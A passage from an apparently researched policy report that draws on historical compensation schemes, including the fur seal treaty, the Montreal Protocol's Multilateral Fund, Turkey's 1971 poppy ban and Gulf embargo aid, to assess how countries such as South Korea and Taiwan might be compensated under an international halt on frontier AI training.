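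Canada and the United States protected the Pribilof herd under a provisional agreement until 1957, when they signed a new convention with Japan and the Soviet Union. Japan and Canada again received 15 percent each of the American and Soviet harvests. The convention also let any member end the whole agreement if another broke the rules and they couldn't agree on a remedy. The FAO chapter describes this as a strong deterrent, because everyone would lose if open hunting resumed.

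The harvest that supplied the payments later shrank. From 1956 to 1968 the United States killed over 300,000 females because its scientists expected a smaller herd to produce more surviving young, but the plan failed. *Management of Northern Fur Seals on the Pribilof Islands, Alaska, 1786-1981* (Roppel 1984) reports that the average harvest of males fell from 71,500 a year in 1940–56 to about 27,000 in 1972–81. Roppel thinks that foreign fishing fleets and discarded nets may also have contributed. Japan and Canada received fewer skins as a result, because recipients of a percentage share bear losses from bad luck and bad management as well as gaining from growth.

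### Which of these conditions hold for AI

The seal treaty needed only four members, and a halt could also begin with the few states that control the AI supply chain. But deterring members from leaving would be harder under a halt than under the seal treaty. The seal hunters could threaten to resume hunting if one member cheated, and the herd could recover from a few bad years. If the members of a halt resumed training to punish a cheater, they would bring back the danger they had joined to avoid, so the threat would be less believable.

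Sealskins were also easy to count, since an official could stand on the beach and stamp each one. Inspectors could count AI chips similarly if they tracked the chips from the factory, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes. Income from permitted AI is much harder to measure, because a company can sell AI as part of a larger software package or book its profits in a subsidiary abroad. A formula based on chips, or on the hours that customers rent them, would therefore be closer to the seal treaty than one based on profits.

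The ban on hunting seals at sea let the herd grow, which produced the extra skins that compensated Japan and Canada. Nothing in AI corresponds to this growth, since a ban on frontier training wouldn't make existing models any better. Demand for inference might grow, but it would probably grow without a halt too. The main benefit of a halt is a lower risk of catastrophe, which coalition members can't sell to fund compensation.

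The largest difference is in the profits that states would give up. Sea hunters probably kept little of what they earned, so a modest share of the skins could replace their profit. Memory makers, however, keep most of their revenue as profit. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $118 billion a year at their recent rates. A 15 percent share would be about $18 billion, and even their entire revenue would cover less than a third of the roughly $400 billion a year that SK Hynix and Samsung could lose. A fund could also draw on cloud providers and other companies that earn money from permitted AI.

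## The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

While the fur seal treaty compensated governments with part of a harvest, the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, came to rely on cash. The layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts, and it was being destroyed by chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Since 1991, rich members have paid poorer ones through the Multilateral Fund to replace CFCs and similar chemicals. By December 2025, the fund had authorised $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to *Replenished Funding, Renewed Ambition*, a briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group.

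The fund pays the incremental cost, which is the extra cost of switching to a permitted alternative. That covers most of what a refrigerator factory loses under a ban on CFCs, but it would cover very little of what a memory maker would lose under an AI halt.

### Why China and India stayed out

The 1987 treaty gave developing countries ten more years than rich ones to cut CFCs, provided they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. But it offered them no money, and rich members promised only to "facilitate" aid, credit and technical help, according to Kelly's *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2004), an evaluation for the World Bank. Development Alternatives' *Implications for Developing Countries of the Montreal Protocol* records that developing countries worried about the cost of substitutes. Chemical companies in rich countries were developing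 most of these substitutes, so Indian and Chinese manufacturers expected to have to buy from those companies.

China and India insisted that rich countries pay all the incremental costs, and they were in a strong position to do so. China's use of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by more than 12 percent a year from 1986 to 1997, when it reached 87,600 tons, according to the World Bank (2014). At that rate, China alone would have used about 380,000 tons in 2010, and cuts elsewhere would have achieved much less.

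At a meeting in London in June 1990, members amended the treaty to create the fund. They started with $160 million for 1991–93 and promised to raise it to $240 million if China and India, which together had over a third of the world's population, joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

### Who pays and who decides

Members that the treaty doesn't classify as developing countries pay into the fund. Their shares follow the United Nations budget scale, which is based mainly on national income. According to the Multilateral Fund, an expert panel estimates every three years what developing countries will need, and all members then negotiate a total. If members agree on $360 million of new money for three years, a country with a 10 percent share pays $12 million a year.

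A country qualifies for money if its consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals per person is low enough. China had become the world's largest producer and consumer of these chemicals by 1997, but it used only about 0.07 kilograms per person, so it qualified easily. A government also has to submit a national plan and propose laws to enforce it. Some early plans had little support from the governments that submitted them, which caused costly delays.

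An Executive Committee of seven developing countries and seven other members approves the spending. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. With all 14 voting, this means at least ten votes, including at least four from each group, so neither donors nor recipients can approve a payment formula or spending on their own. Members have preferred to avoid votes. In 2026 a dispute over a seat on another committee threatened to cause the first vote in the treaty's history, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office.

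If the two-member Executive Council in MIRI's draft treaty also ran a compensation fund, South Korea and Taiwan would have no vote on the payments they received. Giving payers and recipients an equal number of seats would make the fund more attractive to join, but the payers might contribute less to a fund they didn't control.

The World Bank and the UN's development, environment and industrial development organisations carry out the projects and pay in instalments. Before a government receives the next instalment for a project on HCFCs, the chemicals that first replaced many CFCs, it must confirm that it has an enforceable system of licences and quotas, according to a UNEP copy of one agreement. Inspectors also check that the promised cuts have happened.

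### What counts as an incremental cost

The Ozone Secretariat's list of eligible costs includes patents, new equipment, retraining and research to adapt a technology to local conditions. It also includes the higher running costs of a substitute, but only for a transition period. The fund aims to leave a company no better or worse off, so it subtracts any savings from the new equipment.

Suppose a refrigerator factory uses 50 tons of CFCs a year. Converting it costs $500,000 for equipment and $50,000 for retraining, and the substitute costs an extra $60,000 a year during a two-year transition, for a total of $670,000. If the new machines also save the factory $100,000, the incremental cost is $570,000.

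The fund might still pay less, because the Executive Committee sets a cost-effectiveness limit for each type of product. If the limit were $10 per kilogram of annual CFC use, the factory could receive at most $500,000. The fund also excludes the share of a plant that belongs to owners in rich countries. If an American company owned 40 percent of the factory, the fund would pay only $300,000.

Applying the ownership rule to chip makers would exclude losses borne by foreign shareholders. Foreigners own most of TSMC's shares, so a fund with this rule would cover less than half of the company's losses. That would save money without reducing compensation for Taiwanese shareholders, but it would give TSMC's management less reason to support a halt.

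The list also allows cut-off dates, and the committee later refused to pay for converting production lines installed after July 1995. Without a cut-off, a company could build a CFC line cheaply and then ask the fund to pay to replace it. SK Hynix and TSMC are now building plants worth tens of billions of dollars. Negotiators would need to set a cut-off date before companies expected a halt, or at least early enough that nobody could start building a plant to collect compensation.

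### Closing China's CFC plants

The World Bank's first projects in China paid companies one at a time. This was slow and did not control national production, because another plant could expand when one closed. In 1999 the Executive Committee instead agreed to pay China $150 million over 11 years to close its entire CFC industry. The treaty already required developing countries to halve their CFC production by 2005, cut it by 85 percent by 2007 and end it by 2010.

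China made 50,351 tons of CFCs in 1997, adjusted for how much each type damages ozone, according to World Bank project data. China therefore received about $3 per kilogram of annual production under the agreement. India received $82 million, or roughly $3.70 per kilogram, to close plants that made about 22,000 tons.

The fund's list has no heading for lost profit, but it does cover "premature retirement or enforced idleness" of plants that are not replaced. This comes close, because a plant's value to its owner is mainly the profit it can still earn. Assuming, for illustration, that a Chinese plant made a profit of 50 cents per kilogram, $3 would replace six years of profit. If the profit were $2 per kilogram, it would replace only 18 months. The payment could work as compensation because CFCs were a cheap bulk chemical, with much lower margins than memory chips.

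China held an annual auction within its chemical projects. Companies offered to give up a stated amount of production or use, with a breakdown of the costs, and those that asked for the least money per kilogram won contracts. A company that exaggerated its losses risked getting nothing. This method needs many bidders, but only two Korean companies make high-bandwidth memory, and each would know that the government needed its participation to meet the target.

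China closed its last CFC plants on July 1, 2007, two and a half years early. It kept making about 550 tons a year for asthma inhalers, down from a peak of 55,000 tons in 1998, according to an announcement republished by the Global Policy Forum. India stopped production on August 1, 2008, about 17 months early, as Garima reports. Both countries may have finished early because the payments were generous or because substitutes had become cheap.

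The closures didn't entirely last. From 2013, monitoring stations detected rising levels of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, and scientists traced more than half of the increase to China. The Chinese government then cracked down on illegal producers. By then the fund had paid out the money for closing the CFC plants, so it could withhold only the separate instalments it was paying China to give up HCFCs. A chip fund could withhold part of each payment for some years after a plant closes, although an illegal chip plant would be much harder to hide than a small chemical works.

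In a later agreement, made in 2013, the fund promised China up to $385 million to stop producing HCFCs for the uses that the treaty controls. China had 92 percent of the developing world's HCFC production, according to UNEP (2013). This agreement closed two gaps. The money also pays for dismantling idle capacity, and plants that receive it may not switch to making HCFCs as raw material for other chemicals, as UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030* reports. Paying to dismantle idle lines keeps their owners from restarting them, and it would do the same at a chip plant.

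### Results, and a smaller budget

The protocol's members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. MOPAN's *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2020), an evaluation by a network of donor countries, found that the fund had met or was on course to meet the vast majority of its targets for developing countries. It praised the checks before each instalment and the fund's close attention to costs. It also found that the fund's own evaluations described results without explaining them, and that project proposals gave too little attention to whether cuts in these substances would last.

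By about 2004 the World Bank had delivered cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals equal to about 70 percent of the fund's global target, with 40 percent of the money. It did so partly by choosing large companies and leaving most of the small ones to other agencies. Small workshops were harder to find and cost more per kilogram of chemicals eliminated. An AI fund would have an advantage because a few companies make nearly all AI chips.

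These evaluations can't show how much would have happened without the fund. Rich countries phased out CFCs without its help, and some poorer countries would have bought the substitutes eventually. The *Replenishment Report* (2023) from IGSD, an American advocacy institute, puts the treaty's cost at under ten cents per ton of carbon dioxide equivalent avoided. If this counts only the fund's spending, it leaves out what companies and rich governments spent on their own conversions. But the treaty would still be an inexpensive way to prevent warming even if the cost per ton were much higher.

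Members agreed on just under $1 billion for 2024–2026, the largest sum so far, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. In Kigali in November 2026, they agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which only $360 million is new and $335 million is left over from earlier years. The expert panel had estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the agreed sum covers 41 to 57 percent of the estimated need.

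The Ozone Secretariat calls the support adequate, but many delegates said it didn't reflect their countries' needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). Most developing countries now have to finish phasing out HCFCs while making their first cuts in HFCs, the gases that replaced them. HFCs don't harm the ozone layer, but they warm the climate, and members agreed in 2016 to reduce them. Donors can answer that the fund still has $335 million unspent and needs to spend faster before requesting more.

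A government deciding whether to close a profitable industry would worry that, once it had dismantled its plants, it would depend on donors to renew the fund's budget every three years and have less to bargain with. South Korea or Taiwan would probably ask for several years' money in advance, held where the donors couldn't take it back.

### Paid to destroy a gas, and so to make it

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce some HFC-23 as waste. A ton of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 14,800 tons of carbon dioxide, but an incinerator can destroy it cheaply. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, part of the 1997 Kyoto climate treaty, factories in developing countries earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and sold them to companies and governments in rich countries. This scheme was separate from the Multilateral Fund, and it paid factories according to the value of the credits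 instead of the cost of the incinerator.

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tons of the refrigerant HCFC-22 a year, along with 300 tons of HFC-23 as waste. If it earns 12,000 credits for each ton of HFC-23 and sells them for $5 each, the credits bring in $18 million. The refrigerant, at $1.50 a kilogram, brings in $15 million. The waste is worth more than the product, so the owner has a reason to make more refrigerant than customers want, or to run the factory in a way that produces more waste. The legal scholar Michael Wara estimated in 2007 that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant.

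The scheme's rules limited the credits to older factories and capped the amount of waste that counted. But in 2010 campaigners found that some factories had produced more HFC-23 when they could claim credits than when they couldn't. HCFC-22 also damages the ozone layer, so credits under one treaty were rewarding production of a chemical that countries had agreed to phase out under another. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

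Once the credits ended, factories had little reason to keep running their incinerators. In 2013 Chinese producers released 62.5 percent of their HFC-23, according to the World Bank's *China HCFC Phaseout Project Stage II* (2018). China then set up its own subsidy, and by 2016 the share released had fallen to 2.2 percent. Inside Climate News (2021) reports that the subsidy paid less than the credits had and excluded factories finished after it began.

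The official figures may understate emissions. Argentina, China, India and Mexico reported making HFC-23 in 2024, but only China reported releasing any (938 tons). The EIA (2025) doubts the other three reports because even the best equipment lets some gas escape. At the Kigali meeting, members discussed a continuing gap between reported emissions and the amount of HFC-23 in the atmosphere.

A chip fund could repeat this mistake if it paid a fixed sum for every idle production line or unsold AI chip. If the payment exceeded the cost of building a line, companies would build lines to leave them idle. The fund could avoid this by basing payments on cost or on the capacity that existed on a past date.

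### Money or trade restrictions

Besides the fund, trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members by 1990. After the London amendments, members also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members from 1993, and most banned imports of non-members' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Without these rules, countries outside the treaty could have expanded CFC production and sold to everyone else. Members could exempt a non-member that could show it was meeting the treaty's limits.

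China and India's behaviour suggests that money mattered more than the trade rules. Both knew about the rules in 1987 and still stayed out, then joined within two years of the promise to pay them. But the rules had hardly begun to apply before 1990, so staying out had done them little harm until then. India also had a lot of trade to lose later. In 1998 it exported around 60 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it made, and members could not have bought them if India had stayed out.

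Taiwan is the best evidence that the trade restrictions worked. It couldn't join the protocol because it wasn't recognized as a state, and it received nothing from the fund. It still phased out CFCs on the schedule for rich members, largely because its manufacturers depended on exports. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett treats the threat of trade restrictions as central to the treaty's near-universal membership, and the fund as what made joining worthwhile for poorer countries.

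The two tools can partly replace each other, because in the earlier inequality any penalty for staying out lowers the payment a country needs. But a poor country might not be able to afford the switch, however much trade it stood to lose. India and China could also have argued that rich countries, which had caused most of the damage, had no right to punish them.

Trade restrictions would work less well against the main chip suppliers. Members of the ozone treaty could easily buy CFCs from someone other than India, but Taiwan would know that a coalition refusing to buy from TSMC would lose most of its own supply of advanced processors, including those for phones and cars. The threat of restrictions would be more believable against a country that only wanted to host data centres.

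### Which chip losses the fund's rules would cover

The Multilateral Fund's recipients were poorer countries whose companies could keep selling refrigerators and foam. American and European companies that made CFCs got nothing from it when their governments banned the product, although some did well by selling substitutes. South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan are rich, so under similar rules for an AI halt they would pay into a fund.

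Even if they could claim, the incremental cost rule would give them little. Suppose SK Hynix spent 2 trillion won converting its HBM lines to ordinary memory, and its operating profit then fell from 333 trillion won a year, the annual rate in its latest quarter, to 28 trillion, the rate in late 2024. The rule would cover the 2 trillion and none of the lost 305 trillion. All the money the ozone fund has authorised since 1991 would replace about four days of the profit the two Korean memory makers could lose.

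The World Bank's 1993 *World Development Report*, which Kelly cites, gave several reasons why ozone was an easier problem than most, including that no economy depended heavily on the chemicals and that many substitutes were fairly cheap. Neither is true of AI chips. Chips of all kinds make up half of South Korea's exports, and no other product would earn its memory makers as much.

Some losses from a halt would still fit the fund's rules well. TSMC's largest packaging lines may have no other use, so the heading for early retirement of plants could cover them. Retraining for engineers would also qualify. The closest match may be in countries that make no advanced chips. The ozone fund has paid for government offices in 129 developing countries to count chemicals and license imports. Under a halt, many of these countries would need people to register AI chips and inspect data centres, and they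 could reasonably expect richer members to cover the cost.

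## Allies paid to give up a trade: Turkey, the Gulf embargo and Ukraine

The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund pays companies to switch to an alternative. A few times, the United States and its partners have instead tried to make up for the lost trade itself. In 1971 the United States offered Turkey about $35 million to stop growing opium poppies. In 1990 it organised aid for countries that had lost their trade with Iraq, and in 1998 it promised to help a Ukrainian city whose turbine factory had given up an order for an Iranian nuclear plant. In Cold War disputes over technology sales to the Soviet bloc, the United States had relied more on pressure than on money. The cases of compensation resemble an AI halt more closely than the ozone fund does, because South Korea and Taiwan would also be friendly states giving up sales.

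### Turkey's poppy farmers

Opium is the gum that oozes from a poppy's seed capsule when a farmer cuts, or lances, it. Drug companies use it to make morphine and codeine, and traffickers use it to make heroin. American officials estimated that about 80 percent of the heroin entering the United States in the mid-1960s came from Turkish opium, according to the General Accounting Office's *United States Economic Assistance to Turkey* (1974). About 90,000 Turkish farmers grew poppies. The legal crop was worth only $5 million to $6 million a year, out of more than $3 billion for all Turkish farming, but traffickers paid much more than the state did and bought a great deal of the opium.

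In June 1971 Turkey's prime minister, Nihat Erim, decreed a ban on poppy farming that took full effect in autumn 1972. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Turkey to the Department of State*, the American embassy had argued that $35 million was generous for "a fraction of your farmers who are fractionally engaged in poppy farming". The Turkish foreign minister, Osman Olcay, personally thought the $20 million set aside for development would be enough, but said others disagreed. Turkey had reportedly asked for about ten times the American offer.

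The United States eventually pledged $35.7 million. The table, from GAO's *Rescission of the Opium Poppy Growing Ban by Turkey*, shows how much of that money Turkey had received and spent by mid-1974, in millions of dollars.

| Purpose | Pledged | Released to Turkey | Spent by Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 15.0 | 10.0 | 7.6 |
| New sources of income | 20.4 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Collecting the last legal crop | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
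| Total | 35.7 | 15.6 | 11.1 |

The compensation was officially meant to replace the foreign currency Turkey had earned from legal poppy exports. The Turkish government decided to give all of it to farmers, and by May 1974 about 61,000 of them had received $7.6 million, or roughly $125 each for two harvests. For the 1973 harvest alone they received $5.4 million, about as much as a normal legal crop was worth.

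Turkish politicians still complained that the ban caused farmers undue hardship, and the payment formula helps explain why. The government based payments on each farmer's legal sales, according to the State Department's *Airgram A-4489 From the Department of State*. Suppose a farmer had sold 10 kilograms of gum to the state at $10 a kilogram and 5 kilograms to a trafficker at $25. The farmer had earned $225 but could claim only $100. Payments based on sales also did not cover the poppy seeds, cooking oil and fuel that families used at home.

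The rule did give farmers who wanted compensation a reason to sell their last crops to the state. Together with higher prices and immediate cash payment, this helped Turkey collect a larger share of the opium crop than ever before.

The cash was meant to support farmers only until they found other income. No other single crop normally earned as much per hectare as poppies, especially on poor soil, and American officials admitted in 1973 that some farmers might have to move away. The Turkish government was still working out how to choose and manage projects, and it changed leaders several times. Some projects went well. GAO's auditors found wheat and sunflowers growing on former poppy land, and the farmers they met seemed satisfied. But a cattle-fattening scheme reached less than half its target of 50,000 animals, and an American adviser said the most important projects had started only in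 October 1973.

By then the ban had become an election issue. The army had backed Erim's government, and in the 1973 campaign Bülent Ecevit promised to review the ban. On July 1, 1974, Ecevit's government allowed poppies again in six provinces and parts of a seventh, without giving the United States the advance notice it had promised. It cited the hardship to farmers and a world shortage of medical opium, and said it had no obligation to continue a policy that an unelected government had imposed. A Turkish official told GAO that the real reason was domestic politics, since the government had failed to keep its other campaign promises.

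GAO thought the failure to find farmers new income was instrumental in the decision to end the ban. The two explanations are compatible, because ending the ban would have won fewer votes if the farmers had been doing well. But more money might not have saved the ban, because many Turks saw it as surrender to American pressure, and a larger payment could have strengthened that impression.

The two governments disagreed about whether they had made a deal. A resolution introduced in the U.S. Congress in 1974 described the ban as given "in exchange for" the money. Turkey said it had acted alone for humanitarian reasons, although it had signed grant agreements that referred to the American offer. The ban lasted two growing seasons, and American drug officials reported a sharp fall in heroin addiction. The United States kept the $20.1 million it hadn't yet released.

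### A legal market that lasted

When Turkish farmers started growing poppies again, they had to switch to delivering whole, uncut capsules to the state. Eurasianet's *Turkey Postcard* explains that extracting the morphine takes a large factory, so farmers never handle much opium. The state can also check whether the expected quantity of capsules has arrived. GAO had warned in 1974 that the mountains would make the crop nearly impossible to control, but under the new method farmers had little to sell to traffickers.

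The controls worked well. The UN's drug agency said in 2003 that no country had reported seizing opium from Turkish poppies since 1974, according to *Opium Poppy* by Transform, a British charity that wants governments to regulate drugs. India still collects opium gum, and its government estimates that about 10 percent of it reaches the black market. Turkey's success didn't reduce world heroin production, because growers elsewhere replaced the lost supply.

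The Turkish government also gave farmers certainty about their income. In June 1975, before the capsules were ready to lance, it announced that it would pay an average of 18 lira a kilogram for uncut ones. The United Nations' *Turkish Government Announces Scale of Prices at Which It Will Buy* (1975), a draft press release, calls the early announcement necessary to reassure farmers. In the first year, exports of the dried capsules reportedly earned Turkey about $41 million, more than the United States had offered for the whole ban.

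The United States later reserved part of its own market for Turkey and India. Since 1981, a Drug Enforcement Administration rule has required American companies to buy at least 80 percent of their imported raw material for opiate medicines from those two countries. A few other approved countries compete for the rest. Turkey now lets nearly 70,000 farmers in 13 provinces grow poppies, according to *Turkey top opium producer* in Hürriyet Daily News.

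This arrangement has lasted much longer than the grant, partly because it doesn't need a vote each year. Drug companies need the raw material anyway, so they pay Turkey through ordinary purchases. Farmers can use the land and skills they already have, and they keep the seeds. In Afyon, the main poppy province, farmers say the seed oil earns roughly twice as much as the capsules. Turkey also has a continuing reason to prevent smuggling, since it could lose its best customer over a scandal. The compensation grant would have made up for the loss of the legal crop for less than three years.

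But Turkey gave up much less under the second arrangement, so that arrangement's success doesn't prove that a guaranteed market is always better than cash. The American rule guarantees a share of imports but no minimum quantity or price, and it doesn't cover raw material rich in thebaine, which companies use to make oxycodone. Australian growers bred poppies that produce thebaine and won much of that growing market.

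A coalition could similarly reserve the remaining orders for AI chips and memory for suppliers that joined a halt. Legal demand for opium was large enough to replace the legal trade Turkey had given up, but under a strict output cap, orders for AI memory would be far too small to replace the sales South Korea would lose.

### The embargo on Iraq

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, and four days later the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq. Turkey closed the pipeline that carried Iraqi oil to the Mediterranean. Jordan had bought most of its oil from Iraq and sold many of its exports there. Egypt lost the wages its workers in Iraq and Kuwait had sent home.

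Under Article 50 of the UN Charter, a country that suffers "special economic problems" from carrying out Security Council measures against another state has the right to consult the Council about a solution. Twenty-one countries used that right, but the article doesn't oblige anyone to pay them, and the Council had no fund for the purpose. The American government worried that the embargo would fail without substantial aid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aid OKd for Nations Hurt by Embargo*.

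In September the United States therefore set up the Gulf Crisis Financial Coordination Group. According to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, the US Treasury chaired and staffed the group, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank advised it, and any country that gave aid could join. Countries that only received aid were not members. Lord Kennet, a member of the House of Lords, objected that the Treasury's first responsibility was to the United States and suggested moving the group to the UN. The British government replied that this would serve "no useful purpose" (Hansard, 1991).

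By November donors had committed $10.4 billion to Egypt, Turkey and Jordan, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). By January they had pledged $13.4 billion for all the affected countries, to be paid by the end of 1991. GAO's *Persian Gulf* (1991) later put the pledges at $16.2 billion. These sums didn't include contributions to the cost of the war.

The money arrived fairly quickly. By mid-March 1991, seven months after the embargo began, donors had paid out $8.3 billion, or 62 percent of January's pledges, according to *Gulf Crisis Committee Has Paid Out $8.3mn* (1991), a report in the oil newsletter MEES. (The "mn" in the headline is a misprint.) By comparison, Turkey had in three years received only 44 percent of its compensation for giving up poppy growing.

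One reason was that the Gulf oil states had promised two-thirds of the January total. They had the most to fear from Iraq, and the crisis had raised the price of their oil. Even so, Saudi Arabia was slow to pay the cash it had promised, according to *Arab Economics After the Gulf War* (1991), published by MERIP, an American research group on the Middle East.

It is harder to say how much of the losses the aid covered. MEES's *Four Countries Announce Official Estimates of Gulf Crisis Losses* (1990) reports that in September 1990 Egypt and Jordan announced official estimates far above earlier ones. Five days before that report, a memo to the World Bank's president said that funding for Egypt, Turkey and Jordan "seems adequate", but that it was still necessary to check what the commitments consisted of and how fast donors would pay them (World Bank, 1990).

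These questions were sensible because a loan is worth much less than a grant of the same size. In December, Japan lent Jordan $83 million for 25 years at 2.9 percent interest, with no repayments for the first seven years, according to MEES's *Recent Aid Agreements* (1990). If Jordan repaid the loan in 18 equal annual instalments and would otherwise have borrowed at 10 percent, the loan was worth about as much as a gift of $45 million. A table of pledges that counted the full $83 million would show nearly twice the loan's value to Jordan.

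Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wrote off $6.6 billion that Egypt owed them, but the write-off was worth less than that because Egypt would never have repaid some of the debt. If Egypt would have repaid a third, the write-off was worth at most $2.2 billion.

Politics strongly influenced how much each country received. Egypt sent troops to fight Iraq, and besides the Gulf write-off it received $1.5 billion in Saudi loans and grants. The United States cancelled about $7 billion of Egypt's military debt, and the G7 countries agreed to write off a third of Egypt's debt to them once it signed an agreement with the IMF (MEES's *Industrialized Nations Give Commitment on Egyptian Debt Write Off* (1991)). Syria, which also sent troops, received at least $1 billion from Saudi Arabia.

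Jordan was much smaller and more dependent on Iraq, but King Hussein refused to join the military coalition, and the Gulf states cut off their usual aid. Countries farther away did even worse. Many had workers in the Gulf or paid more for oil, and the memo warned the World Bank not to seem interested only in Egypt, Turkey and Jordan. But donors set aside $2.9 billion of the January pledges for all other countries.

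Turkey kept the pipeline shut until 1996. Jordan officially observed the embargo but continued to import Iraqi oil, which the Security Council's sanctions committee tolerated from 1991. Turkey later allowed truck drivers to bring in Iraqi diesel. Both countries had good reason to want exceptions, because donors had planned their aid for a crisis that would end in 1991 and the embargo lasted until 2003. An AI halt could also continue long after its first compensation budget ran out.

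### The promise to Kharkiv

In the 1990s Russia was building a nuclear power plant for Iran at Bushehr. Turboatom, a state-owned factory in the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv, was going to supply the turbines. The United States feared that the project would help Iran develop nuclear weapons and pressed Ukraine to withdraw.

Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, promised in April 1997 to stay out of the project, then changed his mind after the factories objected. American officials offered business loans, export credits, cooperation in space and access to US nuclear technology, according to *US-Ukrainian Nuclear Cooperation* (Zaborsky 1999). They also threatened to withhold aid. Russia made its own threats and offers. On March 6, 1998, during a visit by US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, Ukraine announced that it would not supply the turbines.

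The threat probably persuaded Ukraine more than the offers did. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Ukraine reluctantly pulls out of Bushehr*, Ukraine said it was giving up $45 million, while refusing could have cost it half of its $220 million in annual American aid. In the earlier inequality, the penalty P was larger than the lost income L, so Ukraine had a reason to comply even without compensation. The United States therefore had less need to make sure its compensation worked.

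Turboatom's loss of the order protected American aid, but the company didn't receive that aid. Its managers accused Kuchma of "ignoring national economic interests" and said that Russia had promised them much larger orders later, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kyiv's Pullout from Bushehr Boomerangs in Kharkiv*. The order would have made up 25 to 30 percent of the factory's output for five years, according to a 2000 report that Wikipedia cites.

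The Kharkiv Initiative was supposed to make up for this. American and Ukrainian officials signed it in December 1998, nine months after the announcement, but by then it had grown well beyond its original purpose. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kharkiv Initiative Gets Off the Ground* lists help for small businesses, services, commercial research, privatisation and marketing, none of which replaced an order for turbines. The foundation suggests that the programme may have mattered more to Kuchma, who needed votes in Kharkiv for his re-election, than to the Americans.

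Some of the help was unrelated to nuclear engineering and would do little for a turbine engineer. In 2000 USAID, the American aid agency, paid for five three-week study tours of the United States for people who worked in baking, meat and dairy, food-processing equipment, construction, and fruit and vegetables. The programme's final report, *MTM Productivity Study Tours for Kharkiv, Ukraine*, describes a "dramatic and positive impact" on the cost of living and on local industry, but a programme's own report isn't strong evidence of success.

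The United States also promised about $30 million to modernise Ukraine's nuclear fuel industry, which was widely seen as a "reward" for dropping the Iranian order, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Kiev signs fuel technology deal*. The promise led to a project in which American experts helped Ukraine, which bought nearly all its reactor fuel from Russia, test fuel from the American company Westinghouse. In 2014 Westinghouse agreed to supply six of Ukraine's 15 reactors until 2020 (McPhee, 2015, *The Competition for the Ukrainian Nuclear Fuel Cycle*). The project was valuable to Ukraine, but the supply agreement came 16 years after the turbine decision and did not replace Turboatom's lost work.

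American investment proved even harder to deliver. The American government could encourage companies to invest in Kharkiv but couldn't make them. Westinghouse had been expected to bid for a $1.2 billion contract to finish two Ukrainian reactors. The Moscow Times' *Kiev Picks Russia for Reactor Aid* reports that Kuchma later chose Russian help because he found the conditions of a proposed Western loan unacceptable. Zaborsky blames Ukraine's corruption and economic uncertainty for the shortage of American business.

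Turboatom survived, and around 2000 it was making turbines for China and India and expected its output to grow by 5 to 10 percent, according to the Kyiv Post's *Turboatom fights for independence*. Ukraine kept its promise too, but a Russian factory supplied the turbine instead, and Iran's Bushehr plant began producing electricity in 2011. Ukraine had lost the order to a supplier outside the agreement, and Korea or Taiwan would worry about the same thing in an AI halt.

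### Getting the money to the people who lose

Paying in stages protects a donor, and it let the United States keep more than half of its pledge when Turkey ended the poppy ban. But a government won't keep an unpopular promise for money it doesn't expect to see soon. At the rate Turkey spent the development grant from May 1972 to May 1974, it would have needed about 11 more years to spend the rest. Turkish ministries caused much of the slow spending. The donors of 1990 moved faster partly because they gave loans and budget support, which don't require anyone to design a project, such as an irrigation system, first.

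Speed would matter even more for memory makers, whose profits could disappear within months. A programme to build new industries in South Korea could help later, but it would take years, and the government would need cash or guaranteed orders first.

Who receives the compensation affects how long an agreement survives. A government can sign an agreement for money that mostly helps its own budget, but the people who lose income can vote for its opponents. Turkey passed its compensation on to the farmers, but this wasn't enough to keep the ban. In Ukraine, the government protected its aid while a single factory bore the loss. Korean and Taiwanese voters might reject a halt if their finance ministries were fully compensated but engineers and suppliers got little.

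Paying the losers directly requires a way to measure their losses, which they have reason to exaggerate. Ukraine's foreign minister put the cost of the Bushehr decision at $45 million in March 1998. By December, the Jamestown Foundation reported nearly $100 million for Turboatom and other Kharkiv plants. Around 2000, Ukrainian officials claimed about $500 million, while American officials still said $50 million at most.

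The estimates differed largely because the lowest included only the contract that Turboatom expected to get, while the highest also included business that might have followed. That business was plausible in 1998, when Russia and Iran agreed in principle to build more reactors. But more than 25 years later Iran had completed only one reactor at Bushehr, so a $500 million payment would have compensated Ukraine mostly for sales that no supplier made. A fund compensating memory makers for their long-term supply agreements would face a similar choice between covering the guaranteed minimum payments and covering the much larger totals the companies hope for.

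Even with recorded sales, a fund can set compensation too high or too low if it picks an unusual base year. Turkey used 1971 as the base year for its farmers' compensation. The legal crop that year was worth $8.3 million, about 50 percent more than normal, partly because farmers were selling more of their opium to the state. Korean memory-chip profits have changed much more than that from one year to the next, so the choice of base year would matter more for a chip fund.

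## Chip export controls since 2022: allies asked to forgo sales

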